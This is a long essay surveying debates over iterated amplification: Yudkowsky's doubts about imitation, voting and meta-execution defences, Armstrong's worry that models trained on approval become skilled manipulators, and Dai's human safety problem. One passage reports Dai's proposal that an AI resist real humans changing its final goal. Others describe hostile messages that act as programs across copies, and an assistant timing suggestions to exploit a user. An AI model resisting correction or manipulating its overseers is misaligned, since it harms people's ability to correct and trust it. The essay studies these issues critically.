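This is fairly easy to believe for factual questions, since measurements eventually expose wrong answers. Applying it to philosophical questions takes several more assumptions. Longer thought has to settle somewhere, instead of going in circles or ending up wherever the person's starting opinions led. It also has to settle on a good answer, since thought can settle in an epistemic pit too. The progress has to continue even when the thinking is split into short pieces and passed between people who never meet. Christiano's phrase "good enough" does weaken these requirements, because Hana doesn't need a finished theory of promises to decide against selling the car while she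 is in doubt. But some decisions have no safe way to wait, and for those she needs an answer.

Yudkowsky was less worried about human nature than about the helpers' one-day lives and imperfect copying, which he doubted people's good qualities would survive. He thought a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. He was also "pretty much okay" with giving Christiano or Carl Shulman, another researcher, the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back. There were therefore at least two people he would trust with zhukeepa's button.

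### Copies that are nearly right

Copying was also the part of the idea Yudkowsky liked most. It's easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A system trained only to write programs that pass the first test could hide almost anything in them. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its work would have only the properties of that person's own work.

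Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar can't tell from those of the master Shusaku than one that beats Shusaku. So a program able to imitate people exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence. Looser copies are easier to build, but how safe they are depends on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that was known to be 5 IQ points dumber and otherwise identical, but not one that merely passed as human in conversation, since it could have any flaw that human judges can't detect.

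Christiano agreed that exact imitation isn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer who could see into the weaker model's reasoning could recognize harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations where a model would behave worst. He called both problems hard, and said that a proof that either is impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

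Philosophical judgment is especially hard to copy under these conditions. Developers can check whether a model gets Hana's sums right and even whether it writes like her. But if its sense of what promises are for differs slightly from hers, they might need thousands of unusual cases to notice, and Hana herself might not know which answers were hers.

### Voting out random mistakes

Even perfect copies make mistakes, and a large tree of copies has many chances for one. If Hana splits a question into ten, and the copies do the same for two more levels, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes, each of them one copy answering one question. If each node has a 0.1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1,111, or about 67 percent.

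Reliability amplification reduces this by replacing each copy with several. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority wins, a node fails only when at least two of them fail, which happens about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). Some node in the tree then fails in about 0.3 percent of runs, but the process uses three times as many copies.

Many slips would do no harm even without a vote. For example, a copy that gets a bus fare wrong by ten cents would not change the decision about the car. Christiano was more concerned about a copy that turns against the group. In *Universality and security amplification* he supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge "to watch the world burn", and that an ensemble of copies might reduce this to one day in a billion.

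He needed something more flexible than a majority vote, because a question may have many good answers and each copy may choose a different one. In his procedure, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If one of the three copies is bad, the other two have to be better than chance at recognizing a good answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't agree at all. Then the failure rate stays at 1 percent however often they vote. The procedure also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others. The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent thinking, which is a serious loss for someone with only fifteen minutes.

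*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, an undated note on language models, starts from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority of enough voters is almost certain to be right. The note also describes MAKER, a system that completed a million steps without error by voting among samples from a language model. The result is impressive, but a program could verify those steps, and no program can verify a philosophical view about promises. According to the note, independence is the limiting factor when language models do the checking.

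### Mistakes that every copy shares

Copies of one person don't make fully independent errors, so voting among them can't remove every mistake. Suppose a tenth of Hana's errors are ones that every copy of her would make on the same question. Even with a thousand votes per node, these errors would still affect 0.01 percent of nodes, and at least one node in about 10.5 percent of runs. Christiano noted that if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of him would produce ten saboteurs.

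Philosophical mistakes are probably partly random and partly systematic. Whether Hana remembers wills when she hears the argument about the dead depends partly on chance, such as how tired she is or which sub-answer she reads first, so voting would help if most copies remember. But the weight she gives a promise after considering it fairly comes from her temperament and upbringing, which every copy shares. Using several different people instead of one would help a little, though people from the same era share many assumptions, as a jury from 1600 would have about slavery.

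Voting can even make errors more likely. If each copy independently has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong 64.8 percent of the time. We can expect Hana to get most sums right, but nobody knows whether she is more likely to be right or wrong on a question like the moral status of animals. Voting would probably remove careless mistakes from her philosophical reasoning but not the errors she makes consistently.

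Value drift is also hard to correct by voting. One entrant in the 2018 prize thread argued that voting pulls a stray copy back toward the current group but doesn't correct the group if it has moved as a whole. He compared the process to a random walk that takes thousands of extremely small steps in every round. The real Hana takes part in each round and could notice a problem, but by then she is relying on sub-answers from the models that have drifted.

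### Limiting what each copy reads

If some inputs corrupt every copy, the remaining defense is to keep those inputs away from all of them, which is the idea behind security amplification. Christiano supposes that the complexity of a question can be measured. Let k₀ be the complexity of questions too simple to split, and let k_A be the complexity of the simplest message that would corrupt one person. If k₀ is smaller than k_A, a team can break any dangerous message into pieces too simple to do harm. A team of teams should then be even harder to attack, and so on.

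For example, suppose Hana misbehaves whenever she reads a particular phrase. In the scheme that Christiano calls meta-execution, she learns that there is a sentence with a list of words, but she doesn't see the sentence itself. Each word is held by a copy of her who has seen only that word and can answer questions about it. Other copies work out how the words fit together, so she can act on what the sentence means without anyone having read it. She can also vary her questions at random to make it hard for an attacker to steer her into writing the phrase herself.

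Christiano proposed measuring a question's complexity by how likely a careful person is to produce it when making up questions at random. The person uses many harmless methods, including taking a larger question and picking one of its sub-questions, and the complexity is −log of the probability that they produce the question. "When did it happen?" can come up while answering many larger questions, so it is more likely than any one of them, and therefore simpler. If questions split into 16 parts, each part has to lose about five bits of information (a factor of 32) about the question it came from. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

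He also suggested a test. One person inventing a question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce roughly 200,000 a year, so 100 million questions would take 500 years of work. He expected testers looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, which would reduce the work to between six months and 50 years. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions, and he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

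In this test, an attack is a message that makes someone stop cooperating, which a tester can usually see. But a person who accepts a bad argument about promises goes on being honest and helpful, so testers would have to know the right answer to count it as a failure. Searching for attacks therefore gives much less reassurance about philosophical errors than about sabotage.

Christiano considered arguments that are more convincing than they should be. He hoped that copies could check the steps separately, with one asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises while others hold the conclusion and the premises. The worrying case is an argument that convinces Hana, still convinces her when she reviews a record of how it did so, and convinces her again when she reviews the review. He found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like that, and he wasn't sure he would call accepting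 one unreasonable, since she would be doing so for reasons she endorses. That attitude is sensible for tricks, which tend to stop convincing people who look at how they work, but it doesn't help with an epistemic pit, where every review gives the same result. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### What reading less costs

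People can do some tasks, such as Dai's example of translation, only by considering the whole input at once. A bilingual person has learned from thousands of sentences how to translate French into English, but can't write down what they learned and can only use it by reading a sentence and translating it. Christiano accepted that translation quality would fall under his scheme because no translator would see the whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. In effect, it replaces Hana with a less capable version of her who can answer perhaps the billion most common questions.

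He thought this could be acceptable if the poorer Hana is still "universal", meaning that enough copies of her working together could become arbitrarily smart. They would lack particular skills but could learn to use outside sources, including human translators. Her simple questions and answers would form a small core of reasoning. He doubted that the core would contain answers to deep philosophical questions, and expected it to look more like a solution to metaphilosophy, an automatic version of how humans work out such questions. If amplification worked at all, he thought the core was about equally likely to be one that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people.

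It isn't clear that splitting work among short-lived helpers preserves philosophical skill any better than it preserves skill in French. zhukeepa thought of philosophy as fitting theories to intuitions, and many intuitions depend on the whole case. Hana's sense that she owes her mother the Sunday visits may depend on the illness, what her mother said and how she said it. A copy of Hana who knows only that "person A promised action B to person C" may have a different intuition or none. Splitting the case protects her from a manipulative story, but it also removes many of the details she was judging.

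Creative insight has a similar problem. Christiano suggested that a search through many candidate ideas, judged by other copies, could replace a person's sudden insight. But searching hard may turn up an idea that fools the judges, so they would need the same protection.

### Hostile programs and strange situations

One entrant in the prize thread granted that small inputs might protect each copy, but doubted that they protect the system. The copies can store and pass on information, so together they can probably carry out any computation, as a Turing machine can. An attacker could then send a message that the copies end up running as a program, even though each copy does something harmless. Attackers already do something similar to software in return-oriented programming, where they take control by stringing together pieces of the program's own code. The entrant suspected that any system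 useful enough to answer general questions would be open to this kind of attack.

The entrant also passed on a point from William Saunders, an AI safety researcher. If developers have to accept the weakness and hope that malicious messages are hard to find or rarely work, limiting what each copy reads may make those messages harder to notice. The system as a whole could then lose the security that each copy gains. Someone who reads a whole letter may recognize a swindle that people reading one word each would miss. Christiano's aim was always to make bad inputs very hard to find, so the existence of one doesn't refute him, but Saunders's point casts doubt on whether splitting makes them harder to find at all.

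Vladimir Slepnev, who judged a separate AI alignment prize, raised a problem that can arise without an attacker. He argued that whether a powerful AI is aligned depends mostly on what it does in extreme situations, because having a powerful AI is already an extreme situation. Developers can't easily test those, so he saw no reason to think that even the first training step would preserve alignment there. For example, pleasing Hana and doing what she would want may go together in ordinary life but diverge immediately in extreme situations.

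Christiano conceded that a trained model would lose its advantage in unusual situations, since its rules of thumb come from ordinary ones. He mainly wanted it to stay corrigible. That requires corrigibility to be a coherent idea and easy enough to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also requires techniques that prevent disastrous failures on unfamiliar inputs, and he was less confident about those. Answering a similar objection, he agreed that each round brings new kinds of questions that developers can't sample beforehand. He thought a model could safely be wrong about what people want if it treated its guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible. This seems a reasonable standard for a model, but judging what is irreversible can itself take philosophy, since a society that lets a way of life die out may not notice that it has lost anything.

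### Armstrong's objections

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, by Armstrong, questions whether "preserving alignment" means anything from one round of amplification and distillation to the next. A spam filter serves its users well while it can only sort their mail, but nobody knows how it would behave if it could decide what people send. Each new model gets harder tasks and more options than the last, so good behavior on earlier tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on new ones.

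The copies also lack context. Whether it is acceptable for a driver to run over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting depends on whether it is one of thousands in the city or the last male passenger pigeon. If Hana gives every copy the full background, she loses the benefit of dividing the work. If she instead tries to spell out every trade-off beforehand, she faces the original problem of describing human values.

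Dai replied that the copies only need to be corrigible, which an AI might learn more easily than the right values about pigeons. He added that this advantage "may well be a mirage". The reply weakens the pigeon example because a copy in doubt can ask, but the copy must first notice that the pigeon is worth asking about.

Armstrong's worry about summaries is harder to answer. At high levels Hana can't check the facts herself, so whoever summarizes them for her can push her toward any decision. A bias shared by the copies is enough to do this, even if they don't conspire. Summaries can also mislead by carefully selecting true statements, and nobody has a good definition of an informative summary. A commenter who was working with Ought replied that the method divides work into tasks that people can read, so researchers could trace a bad conclusion to its source and test the few questions that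 matter most morally especially thoroughly. The commenter admitted that this gets messy after distillation. The difficulty could be serious, since a distilled model may reach its answer by shortcuts and leave no tasks to read.

Armstrong also thought that human preferences are contradictory and full of gaps, so Hana would resolve them more or less at random as questions arrived. A religious fanatic might decide not to endorse doubt, and someone else might forget a value when it mattered. Christiano didn't immediately see why inconsistent values in particular were a problem for corrigibility, and suspected a miscommunication. Armstrong replied that they leave the problem poorly defined. Christiano seems right about an assistant, which can serve someone with inconsistent wishes by asking which one matters more today. But in the tree, the person with the inconsistent wishes also writes the answers,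 and the copies she could ask have the same inconsistency.

Armstrong's last worry was that agents with goals of their own, which he called ghosts, might grow inside the process. Suppose Hana asks several copies of the model for a plan and takes the first one she likes. The next model learns to produce whatever wins her approval fastest, and he thought that a few more rounds of this could produce models that are extremely good at manipulating her. Hana might also cause the problem herself if she distrusts the people who will supervise later rounds. She might ask her copies for wording that would sway those people and test it on herself, which would train the next model to manipulate. She could do this out of conscience, to stop her values from drifting.

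Armstrong thought that developers could easily patch both examples, but that patching until nobody can find another hole is "a disastrous way of doing things". He was cautiously optimistic that Christiano or someone else would find a principled solution to ghosts, and far more worried about extracting human preferences correctly. He suspected that if someone solved the preference problem, developers could program a safe AI directly and wouldn't need amplification, though he was least certain of this point.

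He allowed for a smaller version, in which a human with copies of A[10] works on the problem of human preferences and then stops. The commenter working with Ought said that helping people with safety research was one of the main uses they had in mind. That version avoids the most extreme situations, but it still depends heavily on the human. If Hana keeps asking four sub-questions, she and her copies of A[10] do the equivalent of about 168 years of full-time work, all in 15-minute sessions by someone with her philosophical habits.

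## The 2018 argument that humans are unsafe components

Voting among copies and limiting what each copy reads are ways to protect a person who already behaves well on ordinary questions. In December 2018 Dai asked how wide that range of ordinary questions is. Christiano's induction starts from a corrigible human, and Dai thought this starting point needed its own argument. He wrote that designers shouldn't begin by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove that increasingly powerful AI systems stay safe when humans train them and work alongside them.

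Dai starts from the failures of machine learning systems on adversarial examples and under distributional shift. He sees the human mind as, at least in part, a collection of similar modules that evolution put together with little foresight, so the parts that judge what is valuable probably fail in similar ways. If they do, an AI can try hard to do what its user wants and still cause a disaster by giving her choices that her judgment can't handle. Designers therefore have to check whether a design makes human weaknesses worse than an alternative would. Dai also sees an opportunity to transfer power to new AIs designed from the ground up to be safe, or to use AI to support people's existing safeguards, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

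The wiki page *Human safety problem* reproduces a blunter version, in which the human is "a really badly designed AI" whose architecture nobody understands. This AI is full of security holes, doesn't know its own final goals, and is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. The writer concluded that a much more powerful AI can't safely ask the human about whatever action it is considering. It has to find smaller questions that she can safely answer, and infer from her answers what she would say about the whole action. Christiano's scheme for splitting up messages has a similar aim. But someone, or some earlier model, has to identify which questions are safe for her, and a mistake could corrupt her.

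### How much the analogy adds

Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai answered that he used to think of human failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. The comparison had led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behavior around it.

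Christiano's proposed search for attacks uses questions a careful person would make up, and most of those probably lie where people already do well. Getting through 100 million questions without an attack would be good evidence of safety if failures are scattered like bugs. But if people are sensible only in a small range of situations, the same result might only mean that the testers stayed inside that range, and an AI that invents new technologies could soon take people out of it.

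Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick value judgments to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but he wasn't sure the same was true of explicit reasoning. Humans have reasoned successfully about environments very unlike the one they evolved in, while an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one from its training. Dai replied that reasoning is often wrong in the short or even medium run. Given enough time and friendly people to talk to, it might eventually reach correct judgments, but perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Dai thought the equivalent of an adversarial example for reasoning was an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. On balance, Shah agreed that such arguments probably exist.

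Some direct evidence comes from vision. A commenter on *ironing out the squiggles*, a later post about adversarial examples, cited work on "perceptual wormholes", small computed changes to a picture that lead people to see a different kind of object, as a sign that humans aren't fully robust either. The commenter concluded that, for value learning, asking people to rate arbitrary situations is slow and expensive, and also scary if human values have weak points of this kind. The analogy is a good reason to look for failures in human judgment, but it gives very little idea of how common they are, because seeing a dog as a cat is very different from abandoning a promise because of a bad argument.

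### Values that helpful AIs corrupt by accident

The first of Dai's two neglected problems concerns AIs that sincerely try to help their users. Such an AI might give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give essentially random answers. The AI might also offer them things that some part of their motivation can't resist, such as more addictive versions of video games and social media. If Hana asked such an AI whether her promise still binds her, it might give her a persuasive but wrong argument of the kind Dai describes.

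Trying to find out what people most want can also do damage. Dai wrote that an AI doing this could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. Suppose Hana rates household plans out of 10 and never gives a sound plan more than 9, but one plan in a million gets a 10 because it exploits a blind spot in her judgment. An assistant that looks through 1,000 plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan. One that looks through ten million will almost certainly find one and rank it first. Neither assistant intends harm, and the more capable one is more dangerous only because it searches more plans.

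Dai noted that people would invent new addictions without AI too, but he expected AI to speed up such technologies more than it speeds up understanding of how to handle them.

One commenter thought that a well-aligned AI would solve the problem by itself, because an AI with Dai's values would also object to having those values corrupted, and an AI much smarter than Dai would surely notice a danger that he had noticed. Dai replied that other people may be less concerned than he is, and under some alignment schemes their AIs would be no more concerned than they are. He added that even his own AI might face many choices that it couldn't settle alone, and might not know how to ask for his help without risking corrupting him. An overly cautious AI could be paralyzed or make many poor decisions that merely seemed safe, while one that wasn't cautious enough might corrupt him despite trying hard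 not to.

The second answer matters more for iterated amplification, because the method works by asking a human questions. It can't rely on Hana's judgment for questions that would damage that judgment, and the models that choose her questions have to identify those questions.

Another commenter doubted that the problem could be both real and solvable. If nobody can ever detect that certain inputs corrupt human values, the commenter argued, then nobody can fix the problem, and if people can detect it, then their complete values were immune all along. This argument leaves out failures that people can detect only later, with help, or from outside the situation. A gambler may see on Monday the mistake he couldn't see in the casino on Saturday, but by then he has already lost the money.

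### Values that rival AIs corrupt on purpose

Dai's second problem assumes a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others loyal to different owners. Each owner has an incentive to use AI to push other people's values in directions that suit the owner, even when those people lose more than the owner gains.

Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because they can measure success. A car dealer's AI can send out a thousand versions of a message and count how many people decide to keep their cars. Hana's own assistant has a much harder job, because it has to decide whether an article about unreliable rural buses is useful information or manipulation, and it may be both. Nobody knows how to define the difference well enough to train an AI on it. Hana could refuse all outside contact, even with friends, since they might be repeating what somebody else's AI told them, but Dai thought isolation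 would badly harm her moral development.

Dai also expected people with simple values to win such contests. Someone who only wants to glorify a god, or to make the universe as technologically advanced as possible, may see no need for further moral development and can tell an AI to block any message that might change their mind. Someone uncertain about morality can't do that without giving up the chance to learn. Dai admitted that he might be willing to try manipulating people whose values were very likely to be wrong, especially if they were doing the same to him. This supports his argument because it shows how a thoughtful person could join the contest.

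Shah asked why Dai singled out values, since competing AIs could do many other bad things, such as starting an arms race, even if each was aligned with its owner. He preferred to avoid that situation, though he conceded that this looked very hard. Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, for example by merging in a way that each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect each side's prior power, and by then manipulation would have favored people with simple values. This argument that cooperation might come too late depends on attack being easier than defense, and Dai had no measurements of either.

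### The game that evolved creatures

Slepnev, who also comments as cousin_it, objected to Dai listing moral and philosophical reflection among human safeguards. He felt that reflection was the unsafe part because it can lead almost anywhere, and that low-level instincts were the safety check. For example, someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while still feeling instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

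Dai answered with a thought experiment. A person in the future is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient artificial creatures. Dai asked whether she may shut the game down, and whether the answer changes if she first saves its state, or saves it but never plans to resume it. She might be unable to save it but able to recreate the creatures from a pseudorandom seed, a number from which the program always generates the same results, and she might have no plan to do so. The same creatures might appear in every run of the game, with plenty of other copies running elsewhere in the galaxy, some of them forever. Or two copies with identical creatures might be running on her own computer, and she wants to close one. Dai also asked what she owes the creatures in general, such as protection from suffering, or happier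 lives than they would naturally have.

Human feelings about killing developed in a world where a death ends someone's experiences, destroys what they know and can't be undone. These happen together, so nobody needed to know which of them makes killing wrong. In the game, they can happen separately. Saving the state and closing the game stops the experiences but destroys no information. Closing one of two identical copies also destroys no information, but whether it removes any experiences depends on whether two identical lives count twice. Most people probably have no stable intuition about that.

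She can't play it safe by always refusing to shut the game down. Dai pointed out that if shutting it down is fine, refusing could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere. The waste may be small for one computer, but a civilization that runs such simulations on a large scale could make a very serious mistake by shutting them down or by keeping them running.

A commenter tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. On this principle, the player may shut the game down only if she saves it and there is some chance of resuming it. She may delete identical copies if she needs the resources. The seed was a hard case, and the principle didn't settle her general duties to the creatures.

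Dai tested the principle on a universe containing only two isolated computers, each running a different virtual creature. One creature can press a button that blows up the other's computer and earns it a small reward. Aaronson's reason for protecting unique minds is that destroying them deprives the rest of society of what they know. But the creature with the button has no access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing by pressing. If it does have access, and the other creature is suffering terribly with no end in sight, then under the principle it should not press, regardless of the suffering. The commenter replied that the principle made sense in many real-life situations and that he had never claimed it covered every imaginable case. That seems a reasonable defense, but it also concedes Dai's point that the principle, like instinct, works in familiar cases and becomes unreliable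 in strange ones.

Dai tentatively answered that the player may shut the game down only if the creatures' remaining lives would contain more bad experiences than good and their value to society doesn't make up for it. Saving the game without planning to resume it might therefore be wrong, since it would deprive them of good experiences. He said he was very unsure about all of this.

The commenter who trusted aligned AI also questioned whether values can fail at all. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the people who label the pictures, but a person's values have no outside standard, so it isn't clear what they could be wrong about. The commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, not to rank them at random. Dai partly agreed. He suggested that values apply to people's mental models of the world, not directly to the world, so people can't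 evaluate a situation that is too alien for them to model. But a model can also be badly wrong in a familiar setting. He thought that many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much a donation helps. He also thought some values were more arbitrary than others, and that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain has less claim on a person than one learned in childhood or supported by a deep philosophical justification. This makes it plausible that some ways of extending human values to new cases are worse than others by the person's own standards, though it doesn't show that there is a correct way.

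### Instinct and reflection as checks on each other

Dai later moved closer to Slepnev's view. He suggested that fast intuition and slow reasoning are safety checks for each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. The confusion is useful because it gives them a reason to slow down before acting on either.

Dai listed several ways this mechanism can fail. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want. One can be so confident that it overrides the other. And it isn't clear what a confused person should do, since doing nothing is also a choice. Dai thought the mechanism often protects people from manipulation by others, though he counted Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where it failed. He doubted that it would protect them from an AI that searched much harder for weaknesses.

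Shah described similar findings from machine learning. Adversarial examples that fool one deep network tend to fool others with different architectures, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Methods that compare a new picture with stored examples seem to be more robust, though he didn't know whether anyone had combined the two approaches. This modestly supports the idea that two very different faculties protect a person better than two similar ones. It also suggests that many Hanas add less protection than one Hana with both faculties working.

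Dividing the work can weaken this protection. Slepnev's instinct against the golden age depends on recognizing mass killing. In a tree of short-lived copies, one copy might estimate costs, another might define "obstacle" and a third might compare two totals. The copies might then never see a plan to kill people, and so never feel horror. Instinct can protect Christiano's scheme only if at least one copy sees enough of the whole, but this also makes it easier for a hostile message to reach that copy.

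### An AI that answers to idealized humans

Dai's first December post also proposed relying less on actual people by using idealized humans. His example is a detailed simulation of a human brain in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other simulated people for company. Nobody outside can manipulate the simulated people, and they meet new experiences only when they are ready. An AI's final goal could refer to whatever values a group of them would reach after long reflection.

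Running the simulation would take far too much computing power, at least at first. Dai proposed telling the AI that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual humans, perhaps by imitating them or inferring their values. Real people's preferences are good evidence of what the idealized group would say. He credited the solution to a hint from another forum contributor, Vladimir Nesov. If the real humans later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from its final goal.

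One commenter sketched two ways of doing this with existing ideas. A logical inductor could run the slow simulation in the background and use what real people say as evidence about what the simulated people will eventually say. Or the people in an HCH tree could try to predict the idealized group's answers, checking whether any information from a real person had been compromised. Christiano answered yes when Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce an AI that is corrigible by an idealized human. But in the HCH tree, ordinary people with fifteen minutes each would make the predictions, so the proposal would still depend on how well they think.

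Shah at first trusted real people more than idealized ones, because idealized people in a safe environment would be judging hard situations from afar. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, accepted an offer to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens already knew it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that the description hadn't. Dai and Christiano replied that idealized humans could choose such experiences too, once they had found a safe way to have them. Shah agreed and withdrew the objection.

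Christiano acknowledged that two other difficulties were harder to avoid. Slepnev had pointed out that an idealized person might conclude that they were probably in a simulation, which could change how they behave. A simulated Hana who worked this out might answer in a way meant to influence whoever was running the simulation. Dai had pointed out that if people's values after reflection include some selfishness, she might be selfish on behalf of her simulated self. She would want good things for the Hana in the virtual village, while the real Hana needs decisions about buses. Shah noted a similar effect with waterboarding, since a simulated person might refuse a painful experience for her own sake even though the real people need what she would learn from it. Designers might reduce the selfishness by asking only about the real person's interests, but that assumes she will answer honestly.

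Another commenter doubted that idealized humans were better people in any sense. A simulation is likely to be an imperfect prediction of a person, perhaps one that stays sane for only an hour, and it may have worse judgment than the original. Its advantages are its protected environment and its availability where real people aren't available. The commenter thought that a good enough starting simulation might help build more accurate ones, so early errors need not affect the final result. In another discussion of such schemes, a critic worried that people might become twisted even in an ideal environment, and that they couldn't be relied on to notice problems he had thought of himself. Adding many different people would help with that, but it would also introduce group pressure.

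*On the limits of idealized values*, a later essay, questions the view behind such proposals that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. Its author had treated this view as a best guess but found problems of circularity and indeterminacy. Choosing which simulated Hana counts as ideal already requires values, and several reasonable choices might lead to Hanas who disagree about the promise to her mother. Dai's design would give the final word to whichever version the developers picked.

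The hybrid design also reverses part of Christiano's plan, which he hoped would let people fix small mistakes later. Dai thought the AI should start protecting itself early on, because real people might all become corrupted in the same direction before it could tell. In particular, it should resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal. If the developers later discovered that they had defined the idealized humans wrongly, the AI would treat their correction as possible corruption, so the definition has to be right the first time. Dai acknowledged that even idealized humans aren't perfectly safe.

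### Training the overseers instead

Shah hoped for a more ordinary solution, training the humans who supervise AI not to have these faults. He thought this would make the technical problem of alignment a lot easier. The supervisors might decide more slowly, and would be humbler about both facts and morals. Each AI would have its own highly trained supervisors, and would learn from them to consider whether people are ready for a technology before handing it over.

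Dai asked how anyone would train a person to resist an AI that was deliberately trying to change their values. Shah said good habits of reasoning would help somewhat, but that he had mostly been thinking of other situations. Dai also pointed out that the supervisors would have to prevent anyone else from running an AI whose supervisors hadn't had the same training. He thought this gatekeeping role would carry a high risk of corruption, and that it would be hard to design training that reliably prevents it. Shah agreed this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the approach.

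Supervisors would have to be trained on questions that their trainers can't answer, which limits how well anyone could check the training. Practicing patience, or saying "I don't know", would probably reduce the number of irreversible mistakes. But an examiner who doesn't know whether the player may close her game can't tell whether a candidate's answer to that question is good. Christiano distinguished the people who train an AI from the people it ends up serving, and training supervisors doesn't fix the second group's weaknesses.

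This exchange reflected a disagreement between Shah and Dai about whether AI could learn to do philosophy better than its teachers. Shah was pessimistic about designing such an AI, since people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good without much consensus. Dai disagreed because those thousands of years are a tiny fraction of the computation that the universe could do, and because designers wouldn't have to solve ethics themselves. They could try to understand what doing philosophy consists of and program that into an AI, which could then work on ethics. Few people had tried this, so he saw a reasonable chance of progress. He was pessimistic because he thought someone would probably build an unsafe AI before anyone finished this work.

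### Among the reasons to worry about AI

In 2019, after noticing at a conference how much people's reasons for working on AI safety varied, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo sorted the arguments for such work into six kinds, one of which was the human safety problem. The other five concerned superintelligent AIs that pursue a badly specified goal, the difficulty of giving an AI any intended goal, competition that gradually puts AIs with other values in charge of the economy, misuse and accidents, and the likelihood that AI will change the world enormously.

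Ngo thought that the corrupting effect of power was the simpler version of the human safety problem, and that a stronger version came from changes in values over time. If someone's brain ran for a billion years, its values would very likely shift in ways the original person wouldn't endorse. A good future requires some person, or a succession of people, to keep broadly acceptable values for that long. Giving power to a group might help, but he doubted that any known institution was much safer than an individual over such periods. He mentioned an argument from Alex Zhu (zhukeepa) that the problem is roughly the same for a person and a civilization, since both have parts whose goals often conflict.

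Dai asked why misuse was a separate category, since careless or malicious people are also unsafe humans. A commenter replied that misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is the possibility that everyone would become so, given enough power and a strange enough situation. Ngo agreed, and imagined a world government of a few wise and benevolent people with an obedient AI that couldn't help them with ethics. It would avoid the misuse he had in mind but still face the human safety problem. Dai accepted the distinction but would have used his own term for both.

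Dai also thought the list left out an argument he had been making for years, that a good long-term future is a smaller target because it requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He said he had written about human safety problems partly in response to a more hopeful suggestion that corrigible AIs could keep their users safe while some of those users take the time to get philosophy right. He argued that keeping people safe for that long might be very hard.

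Dai wondered why he seemed to be the first to publicize the comparison between human values and machine learning systems. A commenter answered that people had discussed many of the separate problems, though rarely in those terms. Shah said papers on the subject were harder to publish, and that researchers who expect to improve safety in step with capabilities can leave this problem for later. Few people seem to have written about the subject since. Years later, the Alignment Forum topic page for human-AI safety was a stub, and the four posts at the top of its list were all Dai's.

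Ngo later added a note to his list saying that he no longer really thought of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. That may be a sensible way to divide the work for an AI whose goals come from something other than human judgment. It fits iterated amplification less well, because the developers train the AI on Hana's judgment.

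## Does amplification solve philosophical problems or leave them to people?

Christiano wanted iterated amplification to produce an AI that sincerely tries to help Hana. He never claimed that it would work out what she owes her dead mother. He stated the limits of his aim so that critics would know which objections counted against it. Much of the later argument has been about whether a method can leave philosophical problems outside its scope.

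### The secure human test

Christiano's rule of thumb in the prize thread was to imagine replacing the AI with a secure human, a very smart human, or a large group of humans, and to set aside any problem that would remain.

Suppose Hana's assistant thinks carefully about her promise, concludes that it lapsed when her mother died, and tells her so. A sincere friend could make the same mistake, so under the test this isn't a failure of alignment. But suppose the assistant has noticed that Hana agrees to almost anything late at night, and waits until midnight to suggest selling the car. A trustworthy friend wouldn't do that, so this is a failure of alignment.

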